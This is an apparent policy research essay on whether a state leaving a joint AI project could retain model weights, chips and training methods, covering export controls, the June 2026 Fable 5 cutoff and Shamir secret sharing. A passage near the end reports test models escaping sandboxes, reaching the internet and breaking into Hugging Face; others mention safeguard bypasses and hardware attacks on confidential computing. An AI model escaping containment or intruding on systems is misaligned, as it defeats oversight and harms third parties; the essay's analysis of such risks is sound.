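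But Toner, a leading advocate of resilience, says plainly that the argument does not apply to frontier targets. Export controls on chips can't stop someone from running a few of them in a basement, but they are a much more realistic way to limit who can build the enormous clusters that frontier training requires. Denial can therefore do little more than delay a departing state from gaining a particular dangerous capability, but it has a better chance of preventing that state from overtaking its former partners or keeping level with them.

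The case for resilience is also strongest against hackers and terrorists, the threats that Kapoor, Narayanan and Toner mostly discuss. Better network security would help against a hostile state too, but it would do less against one that used AI to plan its campaigns better or speed up its weapons research, which are among the things allies who had fallen out would worry about.

### Having it and being able to use it

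The spread of know-how does not show that a given state can use it after a break. Smuggled nuclear equipment was on offer to Libya, but it was not clear who there could operate it. Showing that AI know-how is harder to recall therefore requires showing that the departing state can use what it kept.

Some of the evidence against this comes from the same side of the debate. *AI as Normal Technology* cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries differ greatly in how well they spread an innovation through their economies. Factories had to reorganise their work before they gained much from electricity, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to meet similar obstacles. A departing state could therefore have an excellent model and gain little from it for years.

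An attacker does not have to reorganise an economy, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, so slow adoption protects former partners more from an economic rival than from a hostile intelligence service. A state that has spent five years inside a joint project has also presumably learned to use what the project made. The partners cannot impose slow adoption, so how much it limits the damage depends on which state happens to leave.

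Former partners have more control over the last steps between an AI capability and actual harm. A biological attack, for example, still requires materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill. Sytsma expects such inputs to remain scarce and controllable after the models no longer are. Restricting these inputs can serve both resilience and denial. Former partners who cannot withhold the model may still be able to withhold something the state would need to cause the most serious harm with it, though a state usually has more ways around such limits than a terrorist group.

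### Old bombs and old models

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that nuclear weapons and AI differ in how they give a state strategic value. With nuclear weapons, what matters is whether a state has them at all, since even the oldest and crudest bomb changes how other states must treat it. The value of AI rises continuously with performance, as it does for aircraft carriers and engines. They conclude that acquiring AI is different in kind from acquiring nuclear weapons.

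However, the same difference can also make AI know-how easier to recall. A state that keeps an old AI model falls further behind each time its former partners train a better one, whereas a forty-year-old bomb design keeps nearly all of its value, since a bomb built from it would deter an invader almost as well as a new one. This lasting value is a large part of why nuclear know-how is so troublesome once a supplier has shared it.

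The continuous value of AI know-how also has a drawback for the former partners. They can succeed completely against a nuclear programme by stopping the state just short of a working bomb, because an unfinished bomb deters hardly anyone. AI has no such threshold, so a state that keeps only half of what it learned may still build a useful, if inferior, model. Partial denial therefore achieves less against an AI programme than against a nuclear one, even though the passage of time achieves more.

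A model's ageing also does little to help partners who feared a particular ability more than losing a lead. An old model is still just as dangerous to a hospital that has not updated its software.

Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception to the idea that AI's value rises continuously, with no threshold. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, though they regard the idea as ambiguous and unproven. If a state left a joint project before it built superintelligence, the state would have an ageing model and perhaps a good idea of how to continue, and its former partners would need to delay it only until they had built superintelligence themselves. If the state left afterwards with a working copy, they could not count on newer models to make that copy harmless.

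## The case that AI know-how is easier to recall

On the opposite view, a state that leaves a joint AI project takes knowledge that it can barely use and that loses value every month. Building and running a model both require chips, which the state's former partners may be able to withhold. Those partners also keep developing better models, so a model that led the field at the time of the break soon falls behind. If both claims hold, the partners can rely on controlling the chips and continuing their work instead of searching the departing state's computers for leftover copies.

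### Knowledge without chips

A country that has finished a nuclear weapon needs its suppliers much less than before, because the fissile material is already inside the weapon and only maintenance remains. A country with a finished AI model still needs chips every day to run it. Its former partners can therefore withhold chips both when the country tries to train a successor and when it wants to use the model it has.

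*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave an early and detailed account of why chips suit this purpose. Unlike software, a chip can't do one person's work while it is busy with another's, and whoever holds it can disconnect everyone else. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Large clusters are hard to hide because 20,000 leading chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Sastry and colleagues treat the near-monopolies in chip production as a main reason why control could work, whereas Horowitz and Kahn regard them as temporary.

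The argument is about regulation in general, but it extends easily to allies who fall out. A state that leaves a joint project immediately loses the use of any jointly bought cluster on another member's territory.

### Chips compared with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare AI with nuclear technology in an appendix. Mines and enrichment plants turn ore into reactor fuel or bomb material, much as chip factories and training runs turn raw materials into an AI model. Both processes are slow and expensive, and inspectors could monitor them.

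They find chips easier to control in one respect. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers goods with both civilian and nuclear uses, and each of these has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chip production have only one. But chips are not radioactive, so border guards can't detect them with the instruments they use for nuclear material, and inspectors can't use emissions to check a state's declarations, as they do with uranium and plutonium.

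A chip resembles a centrifuge more than it resembles uranium, because it does the processing and does not end up in the product. Withholding centrifuges will stop a state that has none from enriching uranium, but a state that already has a hall full of them can continue for years. A departing state with its own data centres could likewise keep using its chips for years.

Sastry and colleagues also admit that the release of model weights has no obvious nuclear parallel. Someone with a bomb design still has most of the work to do, whereas published weights would let someone with moderate machine learning skill skip training, the step that needs the most chips. Their case for controlling chips is therefore much stronger against a state that leaves with only methods than against one with a copy of the model.

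Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also accept that a bomb and a large AI model both require finite physical inputs that few states have. But they think the differences between the technologies matter more. They believe governments could control who builds the most advanced models, but that stopping a model from spreading once it exists is nearly impossible. When they wrote, many models only one generation behind the best were already free to download.

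Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose securing chips, research ideas and weights together. Developers use chips and ideas to produce an advanced model's weights, so a leak of any one of the three makes the others easier to do without. They want governments to treat advanced chips much as they treat enriched uranium. But their non-proliferation plan is meant to keep AI from rogue actors such as terrorists. They consider it implausible that a developer could keep its secrets from a superpower, and they think released weights cannot be recovered. The plan fits a former partner badly, even a small country, because the project has already shown it the ideas and perhaps given it the weights, leaving only the chips to withhold.

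### How much a shortage of chips prevents

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Sastry and colleagues had suggested a few dozen for a single copy. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because monitoring every small cluster that could run one would be much harder. Stopping a state from using a model it already has is therefore much less effective than denying it the next model, at least if one copy is enough for the state's purposes.

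Lennart Heim, a lead author on the 2024 paper, predicted in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that China would probably match American models that year despite export controls, but argued that this was the wrong test. A country with less computing capacity can still train a leading model, but it can't run as many copies. Heim put America's computing capacity at roughly ten times China's, which would let it run about ten times as many "AI employees". On this version of the argument, the departing state keeps an excellent model but can supply it only to a few ministries and laboratories, not to the whole economy. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that knowledge is useless without chips.

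The claim becomes stronger if models need more computing for each answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers a future in which most progress comes from letting models reason for longer. Whoever steals the weights must still pay for that reasoning, which would cost much more than the avoided training if the thief used the model as widely as people use leading models. If each answer takes a hundred times as much computing, the same chips can run only one per cent as many copies. But developers can also use long reasoning during training to produce better examples for the next model to learn from. Some of the benefit then ends up in the weights, and a state that steals them gets it without paying for the reasoning that produced it.

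The denial argument also assumes that the departing state has too few chips of its own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a classification of countries into a "Compute North" with chips fit for training, a "Compute South" with chips fit only for running models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. Denial could leave a Desert country with a model it can't run. A country in the South could keep using the old model but not train a new one, and a country in the North could do both. The argument therefore applies least to states that bring chips to a joint project, which are also attractive members.

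A state with no chips can try to rent them, so denial has to cover rental as well as sales. An American rule of November 2026 moves in this direction by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Chips must also stay scarce. In the strict-enforcement scenario of Rhodium Group's December 2026 study, *Recursive Self-Denial*, America has 17 times China's computing capacity in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only five times if it grows quickly. The partners must control the supply, too. The leading chipmaker relies on Dutch machines, so if the Netherlands left the project that Belfield sketches, it might have more to withhold than the remaining members.

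### Staying ahead

The ageing argument applies even if a departing state copies the project's work when it leaves, because that copy is worth less each time the remaining members train a better model.

*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, combines the ageing of know-how with the denial of chips. In its scenario, China steals American training methods and finished weights but stays three to six months behind through 2028, because it has about 15 per cent of the world's advanced chips and the United States has about 75 per cent. More talent would not make up the difference, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. In the group's model, even a research workforce a thousand times larger would speed up progress only 25-fold. These are forecasts, and the group accepts that China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances came in the 2030s. A departing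 ally would be worse off than China in this scenario in one way, because it would take one batch of secrets and then have to find new sources. But it would have received that batch openly, with colleagues to explain it.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that rivals who stole weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage. This is compatible with the stolen weights becoming outdated, because a state that was years behind can catch up at once and then start to fall behind again. How much that matters depends on what the state does in the meantime.

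The arguments from ageing and denial are also in tension. Ord estimates that the value of getting a GPT-4-level model without training it fell about fourfold a year, because training an equivalent became cheaper. But it became cheaper for the departing state too, so fast progress makes the stolen model less valuable and the missing chips less of an obstacle. Barnett warns that such progress could eventually make chip-based controls infeasible. The two arguments are compatible only at the frontier, where Toner also expects chip controls to work best.

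The remaining members must also keep advancing, and they may not want to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), the essay also asks Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. The two requests are linked because, as Rhodium Group points out, on this reasoning the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows down too. Partners who pause to make their models safer benefit less from the ageing of a former member's know-how and have to rely more on denial.

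The remaining members may also be unable to keep much of a lead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best US and Chinese models shrank from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three months while the United States was tightening its chip controls. Hendrycks also said in an interview with Lawfare that neither country can assume it will have a substantial lead over the other. If the remaining members are only a few months ahead, the know-how of the state that left has lost little of its value with age.

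A state can also get more out of an old model by letting it work longer on each problem. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains that smaller models can approach the abilities of larger ones in this way, within limits. Ord gives a rule of thumb for the exchange, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

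Suppose the former partners train a new model with ten times as much computing. By this rule, the departing state could match it by using about 27 times as much computing on each answer (10 to the power of 1/0.7). It would need about 720 times as much to match a hundredfold increase. Ord adds that many methods stop helping beyond some point, and that they help more with mathematics and programming than with other work. A state with few chips could therefore keep an old model competitive on a handful of important problems, but not in everyday use.

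### Losing a lead and losing an ability

An ageing model keeps all its abilities, so its age protects the former partners mainly when the departing state uses it to compete. In trade, or in a military campaign where both sides plan with AI, the newer model will tend to outperform the older one. But the departing state does not need a better model than its former allies have for some of the uses they would fear most.

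A model that is behind in general can still be close to the best at work that is useful for a cyberattack, such as finding security flaws. The economics blog Noahpinion judges American models still better than Chinese ones, but it cites a report that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws in software. That put it close to Mythos 5, a model to which Anthropic restricts access. Chip controls may not help much here. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that MacBooks, which no export control covers, can run many advanced and potentially dangerous models. As a model ages, defenders get some protection because they can use newer models to find and repair the same flaws first, but only if they install the repairs.

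Surveillance is almost the reverse. A government can keep using an old model to read its citizens' messages, because it is not competing with newer models and progress at a foreign laboratory does not make the messages harder to read. But reading everyone's messages requires running the model an enormous number of times, so a shortage of chips would limit how many people the government could watch.

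The former partners have the least reason to be reassured about weapons research. The physics and chemistry stay the same, so a model that can help with a design problem today can still help with it in ten years. The state also has to solve each problem only once, and it can run the model on a few chips for months to do so.

If a departing state has a model good enough to do AI research, it could use that model to develop better ones. Barnett counts such models as catastrophically dangerous because running them could produce rapid progress in training methods without a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that a state secretly automating research in breach of an agreement would probably need both capable weights and unmonitored chips. If the state already has the weights, its former partners can no longer count on its models becoming outdated,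 and how fast it catches up will depend largely on how many chips it can get.

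## Whether a departing member can take the model weights

The arguments on both sides change if the departing state has a copy of the weights. Whether it has one depends on who held the file and the keys to it while the state was a member. A joint project could keep the weights on its own machines and give members only hosted access. It could encrypt the weights so that no member can open the file alone, or give every member a full copy.

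### The size of the file

The storage a model needs is its number of weights, also called parameters, multiplied by the bytes used for each one. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot published in July 2025, is about this size. A network link that carries 10 billion bits a second can move a terabyte (eight trillion bits) in about 13 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, the transfer takes about 27 minutes.

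The developer can slow the removal of weights stored in its own buildings, but not of a copy that a member already has at home. An answer to a user's question is usually a few thousand bytes long, so a data centre can serve many customers without sending out anything as large as the model. When Anthropic tightened the protection of its weights in May 2025, its measures included a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. At a limit of 10 million bits a second, for example, a terabyte would take more than nine days to transfer, giving somebody a chance to notice.

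### Copies that nobody could call back

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial licence. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept downloading and adapting the model. Meta knew whom it had approved, as partners in a joint project would know who had access, but this didn't enable it to recover the weights.

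A Microsoft team also failed to recall a model in April 2024. It published WizardLM-2 and withdrew it almost immediately because the team had missed a required test for toxic output, but users who had already downloaded the weights put them online again. These developers were dealing with members of the public, most of whom had no strong reason to defy them. A state that had just broken with its allies would have a stronger reason to keep its copy and more places to hide it.

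*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that conditions on a copy of the weights are hard to enforce because anyone who has the weights can cheaply retrain the model to remove its developer's safeguards. Meta's licence for its later models prohibited military use, yet Chinese military researchers allegedly used them. A joint project could write similar conditions into its treaty, but once a member had left with the weights, the others would have to enforce them from outside. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

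Developers therefore have to take precautions before they hand over the weights. Özcan and colleagues report that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages this because open-weight models are so hard to monitor after release. A joint project could go further by giving its members a weakened copy and keeping the full model at a central site. The members would have to accept having a worse model than the central site.

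If every member has a full copy of the weights, the remaining members can ask a departing state to delete its copy but can do little to check that it has. Inspectors can recognise an exact copy of a file by computing a short checksum, but changing a single parameter changes the checksum, and inspectors can only search machines they know about. The project could also give each member slightly different weights, so that investigators could trace a leaked file to its source. This might discourage a former member from passing its copy to a third country, but wouldn't stop it from using the copy itself. The remaining members can do little about that except restrict its access to the chips needed to run the model and stop sending it updates.

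### Hosted access and the cutoff of June 2026

A departing state that had only hosted access has no copy of the weights to return, and the provider can close its account. Anthropic's customers similarly lost access to the company's two newest models in June 2026, when the US government forced it to withdraw them.

Earlier that month Anthropic had expanded Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use its strongest models to find security flaws in their own software. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to join. The next day Anthropic announced about 150 new participants in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements before it could use the model, then Claude Mythos Preview.

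On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

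The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described this as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Both had reasons to favor their own version, but the disagreement didn't delay the cutoff because Anthropic complied before arguing its case.

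American allies got no exemption. Britain asked for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). On 26 June the US government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department's letter, which Tech Policy Press quotes, removed the licence requirement for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing the models.

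The order probably delayed ENISA's access to Mythos 5 rather than ending access it already had. ENISA had an offer but was still outside the programme when it met Anthropic on 18 June, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*. An EU spokesman did not confirm that ENISA had access until 10 September, according to an AFP report published in The New Indian Express as *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). *Access is Not Safety*, an essay by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey published by Uppsala University, says instead that ENISA and NATO received Mythos 5 on 2 June and lost it ten days later, but the model was not released until 9 June. European customers of Fable 5, however, did lose a model they were using.

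The episode shows how quickly a provider can withdraw a hosted model from users worldwide, but it is weaker evidence about what a withdrawal achieves. The two models had been out for only three days, so few users can have built much around them, and the people affected were customers, not a hostile state that had prepared to lose access. A joint project that gave each member government its own accounts would have an easier task than Anthropic did, because it could shut out one state without disturbing the rest.

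A former member also keeps what it has already obtained from the model. By early June, Glasswing's first 50 or so participants had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Closing an account doesn't delete the user's copy of such a list, and a state that had looked for flaws in other countries' software could still exploit any that nobody had repaired. The former member may also have saved enough of the model's answers to train its own model. The provider, however, has records too. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, and a joint project that kept its records for longer could work out what a former member had learned and which flaws to repair first.

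### The host's power over the others

Whoever runs the servers can recall a hosted model, and so can the government whose laws apply there. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) describes the first time the United States enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The weights of a hosted model never leave the provider's servers, so a control on the weights alone wouldn't restrict ordinary users. It would still apply to foreign employees, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. If a joint project kept its servers in the United States, this rule could affect the engineers other members had sent to work there.

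Whether American law allows such a wide order is uncertain. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over a network, so the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to remote access. In May 2025, the Trump administration rescinded a rule that would have put model weights on the control list, as the Harvard Law Review notes. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, wrote in October that the government's newer framework for frontier models was still unpublished, and that outsiders couldn't tell whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A state negotiating to join an American-hosted project would have trouble finding out what it could rely on.

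Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey see this dependence as a reason for middle-sized economies such as Sweden to build frontier models together. They point out that the best cyber capability available to Europe comes from a private company under a foreign government's licence, which that government can revoke at will. After the June order, French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, a French developer. Hosted access is unattractive to potential members because it is easy to recall. A state paying a large share of the cost may insist on a copy of the weights because it has seen others lose their access.

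The protection also fails if the state that hosts the servers leaves, because that state keeps the weights and everyone else loses access. A project with one host therefore has good means of recall against every member except the host, which can do the most damage by leaving.

### Joint custody

Joint custody is meant to solve the problem of the host. Forethought, a research organisation, describes the idea in unusual detail in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It proposes a project, modelled on the international satellite organisation Intelsat, to build AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

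The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could carry most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to off switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders so that six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them.

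Forethought's main worry is that the United States might take over the data centres after the project had built AGI, and it wants the switches and the encryption to prevent this. The same measures would restrain a smaller member that left. If Japan left with its part, it would need five other founders to help it open the file, while the remaining eight could still open it without Japan. Decryption requires six founders, regardless of how many votes they hold, so in principle six of the others could also open the file without the United States.

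The off switches are less reassuring because stopping a data centre doesn't erase the weights stored there, and a government that seized the building could look for a way to restart the machines. A founder that left on bad terms might also use its switch against the others before they could disconnect it. Forethought concedes that the United States might never accept the arrangement. In a footnote to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, it suggests that each founder could instead own a fixed share of the chips and be able to destroy that share. This would let the founders punish a member that broke the agreement, but not recover any weights it had already copied.

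The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix has no clause on members leaving. It also omits the switches, the divided weights and the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree to major decisions, all of which are in the proposal. The treaty makes the organisation the owner of its models, which would give the remaining members a legal claim against a former member that had a copy, but no means of retrieving the copy.

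A state that left would presumably become a non-member. Under the draft, non-members in good standing may buy hosted access to some of the project's models and receive a share of the profits, as long as they don't attack members or train very large models without permission. A departing state would therefore have something to lose, but the treaty would still need to require it to surrender its part of the key.

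### Dividing a key

In footnotes, Forethought suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose that three members, A, B and C, want any two of them to be able to recover a secret number, 7, but none of them to be able to do it alone. They choose a random slope, say 3, which gives the line 7 + 3x. Each member receives the line's height at a different point. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the heights are 10, 13 and 16.

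Two points determine a line. If A and C combine their shares, they can see that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step. They then go one step back from A's point, to x = 0, and find the secret, 7. B can't work out the secret alone, because B has only the 13, and lines from many different starting heights pass through that point. Practical versions use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock, so that one share reveals nothing about the secret. To require six members out of nine, the project would replace the line with a more complicated curve that takes at least six points to determine.

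In practice, the secret would usually be the key that decrypts the file, because the key is a number of fewer than 80 digits and the file is a terabyte. Each member could then store the whole encrypted file but could not read it alone. Whoever generates the key knows it, so the members would need to create it jointly or use a machine they all trust to generate it.

If B leaves, A and C can make its share useless without changing the secret. They choose a second line that passes through zero, such as 5x, and add its height to their own shares.

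| Member | Point | Old share, from 7 + 3x | New share, from 7 + 8x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x = 1 | 10 | 15 |
| B (leaving) | x = 2 | 13 | none |
| C | x = 3 | 16 | 31 |

A and C can still recover 7 from their new shares. If B combined its own 13 with A's 15, it would get 17 instead of 7. But A and C must also destroy their old shares, because if B obtained the 10 or the 16, it could recover the key and open any copy of the encrypted file it had taken home. Encrypting the file again with a new key wouldn't help, because B's copy would still open with the old one.

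The method also depends on members leaving one at a time. If B and C left together, they could open the file and A could not. Requiring more shares makes this less likely but lets a smaller group block the others. Under Forethought's rule of six out of nine, any four founders could prevent everyone else from decrypting the model.

### Who controls the machines

Secret sharing protects the weights in storage, but the project has to decrypt them to run the model. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a frontier model. The decrypted weights therefore stay on the machines running the model for months at a time, and a state that controls those machines may be able to copy them without the other members' shares.

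Chipmakers offer a partial remedy called confidential computing, and Nvidia has built a version into its AI chips since the H100 generation. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area. It can also produce a signed statement of which program it is running, and the members could refuse to release their shares of the decryption key to any machine without the right statement. If this worked perfectly, a member could host the model in its own data centre without its staff being able to read the weights, and the other members could stop the model at its next restart by withholding the key.

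Hardware protection does not yet work that well against someone who has the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to defeat the protection in recent Intel and AMD server processors. They showed that it also undermined the security guarantees of Nvidia's chips, which rely on those processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, which manufacturers generally don't promise to protect against. A bank that rents servers from a reputable cloud company may find this acceptable, because it mainly worries about outsiders. But a state that hosts part of a joint project owns the building and employs the guards, so after a break with its partners it can work on the machines for as long as it likes.

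The ordinary security of model weights also falls short of what a joint project would need. The protections Anthropic introduced in May 2025 were meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, but a former partner is a state and may have had its own people inside the project. In July 2026, as Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. None of this required stealing weights, but keeping weights secure also depends on knowing which machines can connect to the outside, and two leading developers had got that wrong.

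Forethought expects that a joint project with a monopoly on AGI could protect its weights more easily, though it also warns that involving more countries could make security harder. Whether a departing member could take the weights depends largely on how many sites hold them in readable form. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want European countries to pool their data centres through distributed training, in which sites in several countries work on the same model. In the most common form, each site keeps a working copy of the whole model and regularly combines its changes with the others'. Every host would then have the readable weights on site, whatever the treaty's rules on keys. The project could instead place different layers of the model in different countries, so that a departing host would keep only a fragment. The sites would then have to exchange data at every step of the calculation, which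 is slow over long distances, and the remaining members would need a spare copy of the missing layers.

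## How fast training methods spread and go out of date

A joint project can keep a weights file on a few guarded machines, but its engineers need its training methods every day, so the methods end up in code, documents, slides, messages and the engineers' memories. Outsiders can also discover the methods independently or work them out from the finished model, and better methods keep appearing. The faster methods spread and go out of date, the less a departing state's secrets are worth. But fast spread also helps that state, because it keeps learning from others after it leaves.

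### What makes a method hard to contain

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in AI research, safety and security for their RAND report, mainly through a workshop in May 2025. The report lists 44 ways an outsider could obtain a developer's methods, including stolen passwords, unpatched software, bribery, wiretaps, planted job applicants and compromised suppliers. Most of these could also be used to steal model weights. Six apply only to methods, and five of those involve someone seeing, hearing or remembering something, such as a stranger reading a screen over an engineer's shoulder or getting a former employee to talk.

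The experts ranked human spying as the highest-priority threat, ahead of hacking. They also thought that an amateur with $1,000 and a few days could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees, because these routes rely more on the developer's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. These are judgements about what is feasible, not counts of actual leaks. A former partner would have an easier task than any attacker the experts considered, because the project deliberately showed the partner's engineers its methods.

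How much of a method those engineers can remember depends on its size. Someone can explain a tuning trick in a few sentences, but a complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody can memorise. But size is a poor guide to value. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A project that guarded only its largest code bases could lose its most valuable ideas in conversation.

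Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also consider a method's shelf life, meaning how long it gives its holder an advantage. The advantage can end because a better method replaces the old one or because somebody else discovers the same thing. The difference matters for recall because a replaced method is worth less to the state that took it, while a rediscovered method still works as well as before and the former partners have only lost their reason for wanting it back.

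RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each engineer only the part of the work they need. At the two strictest of its five security levels, a developer would also need isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on its researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to change how the whole organisation works. Governments send engineers to joint projects partly so that the engineers will learn, so letting them see only fragments of the work would remove one reason for joining.

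### Secret by law or public by habit

Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 automatically classifies certain nuclear weapons information from the moment it exists, no matter who produces it or how. The rule applies even to a student who works out a bomb design from library books. In 1976 the government classified the work of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who had done roughly that.

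AI has no such rule, and its researchers have usually published their work. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, and researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Leading developers now hold back more of what they find, but for commercial reasons, and they can change their minds.

A joint project could adopt its own version of "born secret", but even the nuclear rule has not always kept information from spreading. In 1979 Howard Morland used public sources and interviews with scientists and officials to write an article about the hydrogen bomb for the magazine *The Progressive*. The Department of Energy sued to stop publication, arguing that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together. The court granted a preliminary injunction, but the government dropped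 the case later that year after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the magazine then ran the article. A secrecy rule in one member's law also has limited force over another member's engineers once they return home.

Governments that restrict AI exports seem to accept that they cannot recall what is already public. China's draft export controls of October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies but exempt any already disclosed in papers or open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

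Developers still do not publish the full set of methods behind a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the training data details that the standard definition of open source requires. A state that relied on papers and downloads would have to work out such missing details by experiment, though engineers who had spent years in a joint project might already know them.

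### Engineers who change employers

Courts can recover stolen files much more easily than they can control what employees remember. In 2017 an American judge ordered Uber to return documents that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had taken from Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, and to keep him away from Uber's work on laser sensors. The order restricted his work at Uber but could not erase what he remembered. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese firms. A conviction like this may deter other employees, but it does little to recover whatever the firms have already learned.

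Most engineers who move to a competitor do so legally. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that would stop employees from joining a competitor. In 2025, Meta hired a group of researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new laboratory. The law lets engineers who move use their general skill but not their old employer's secrets. This limit is hard to enforce because some of the most useful knowledge is about what failed, and a researcher who skips an experiment because it wasted three months at a previous employer leaves no evidence for a court to examine.

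A joint project would have even fewer ways to recall know-how from a state that left. The state's engineers would mostly be its own citizens, as the foreign trainees in nuclear programmes were, so the remaining members could not recall them. The members could forbid their own staff to travel to that state or accept jobs there, which would at least prevent it from hiring the people it lacked.

### What outsiders can infer from a model

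Some training methods leave no visible trace in a finished model, but the central idea behind reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, became obvious as soon as a developer released one. OpenAI had an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, by November 2023 and kept it secret for about ten months, according to *How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post by Buck and Anders for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The post adds that OpenAI is said to have wrongly assumed that its competitors already knew the method, which would mean that even a developer can misjudge how long its own secret will last.

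OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months later. OpenAI's visible lead in reasoning models was therefore short, and its method had been secret for longer before the release than it was afterward. The four months don't measure how long copying takes, because DeepSeek may have started before it saw o1. DeepSeek also published a description of how it had trained R1, which gave everyone else a written account of a method that OpenAI had kept secret.

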